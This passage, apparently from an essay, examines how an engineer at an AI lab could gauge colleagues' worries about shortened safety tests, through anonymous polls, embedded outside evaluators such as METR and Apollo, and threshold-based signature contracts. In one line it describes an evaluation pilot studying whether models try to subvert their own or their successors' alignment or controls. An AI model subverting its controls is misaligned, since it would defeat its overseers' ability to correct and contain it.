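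The custodian can reduce this risk by reporting only the department's total, or by leaving out any group with fewer than, say, ten respondents and checking that readers can't work out its result from the others. Questions about seniority or visa status need the same care, because there may be only one team lead on an H-1B. Even a department total would reveal everyone's answer if it came to 100 out of 100.

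### What surveys of lab staff have measured

Anthropic has polled its own employees on a large scale about AI progress and jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91 percent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of those staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. These answers don't show how many employees think Anthropic's safety tests are adequate.

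Anthropic ran the staff survey internally from 9 to 12 August 2026, according to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report. It drew 1,334 responses from all departments, and people could skip questions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That suggests a response rate of roughly a quarter, though this is an estimate based on figures from different dates, not a reported rate.

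If all 1,334 respondents answered the question about Nobel-level discoveries, about 1,214 of them said yes. Three-quarters of the company did not take the survey, so the share of all staff who would say yes could be anywhere from 23 to 98 percent. It is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range, because people who doubt that AI will make such discoveries have no obvious reason to avoid the survey. That reasoning does not apply to the engineer's question, because the people most worried about the tests may also be the most afraid to say so.

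It is unclear how well the poll protected people's anonymity. That matters little for a forecast about science, which few people would mind their manager reading, but it would matter a great deal if the company asked whether its managers were cutting corners. In an earlier survey, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they used its Claude models, and recruited some of them by contacting them directly. That may be fine for studying productivity, but it would be a poor way to find out who distrusts management.

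A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that labs survey their staff about how much AI speeds up research, using questions written by outsiders. Outsiders could also prevent loaded wording in a survey about safety, but the lab would still collect the answers. An outside organisation that asked staff at several labs the same question would be easier to trust, though it would have to verify respondents' jobs without alerting their employers.

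### Could staff tell the outside evaluators?

The engineer might also take her concern to the outside evaluators who now work inside some labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

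This gives METR more information than it had for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it made no redactions. It is still unclear whether METR may now ask staff what worries them, or publish a count of their answers.

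At OpenAI, the rules for one evaluator, Apollo Research, are clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that assessors' access can include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

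Suppose 30 employees tell Apollo that a safety test was cut short. Apollo might be able to confirm this from the test records and publish it without mentioning the employees, which would be better for the engineer than a letter. But Apollo would find it hard to confirm independently that 30 people were worried, and OpenAI could then keep the number out of the report by declining to attest to it.

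The evaluators also have limited assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations by Transluce staff. A complaint about shortened alignment tests might fit their work, but one about a careless product launch probably wouldn't. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

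Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Before anyone relies on evaluators to hear concerns, the lab would need to put in writing what employees may tell them.

An evaluator working inside the lab could in principle run a credible poll, because it would be well placed to check who belongs to a department. The evaluator would need the right to publish the total even if the lab disliked it. It would also risk losing its access to the lab, which is a reason for the engineer to look for someone else to do the count.

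### Counting first and naming later

The engineer could hold a verified poll and, if the count is high, offer her colleagues a contract. The count would give her a better basis for choosing a threshold than a few conversations.

The poll could also ask how long the list of names would have to be for each person to join it. Suppose 20 people would sign whatever happened, 50 want a list of at least 60, 15 want at least 80, and the remaining 15 wouldn't sign. A threshold of 80 would produce 85 names if everyone followed through. But if a tenth of them didn't sign, the letter would have only 76 or 77 signatures and fail. With a threshold of 60, losing a tenth would leave 63 of the 70 willing signers, and the custodian could publish.

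A high count may make the contract unnecessary, because the lab might change the schedule once it learns how unpopular the schedule is. If the lab doesn't change it, the engineer still has to collect the signatures in secret.

Even people who know that 85 colleagues agree may expect most of them to be too nervous to sign. Publishing the count also alerts management, which then has time to make a partial concession or send infiltrators before the custodian has any signatures.

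#### If the count is low

Suppose the custodian reports that only 25 of the 100 people think the tests are too short. If another 65 say the tests are long enough, the engineer has learned, without exposing anyone, that most of her colleagues disagree with her. She could still try a contract with a threshold of 20 if the 25 would be safe on such a short list.

If only five say the tests are long enough and 70 don't answer, the result is much weaker evidence of what the department thinks. Management can still announce that just 25 people complained, and supporters who hear this may doubt that a contract with a threshold of 70 is worth signing. A failed contract might have stayed secret, but the poll makes the lack of visible support public and could prevent a letter that would have succeeded.

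The custodian could promise to publish the count only if it reaches 60, but people could then infer a low count from silence, much as they can when a contract's deadline passes. Counts released under such a rule can also mislead outsiders. If ten departments hold polls and only the two with high counts publish them, outsiders learn little about the lab as a whole.

The engineer could avoid the gap between the two stages by asking both questions at once. Each person would tell the custodian whether to include her in a count, and separately whether to publish her name if at least 70 people allow it. If at least 70 do, the custodian publishes their names, and otherwise only the count. People then decide whether to allow their names to be published before a low count can discourage them, and their answers are still useful if the letter fails.

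One drawback is that the custodian again holds names that could leak. Another is that some people who would have signed a contract may choose only to be counted, as some of the Berkeley students may have done. If the engineer mainly needs names, it may be better not to offer the count.
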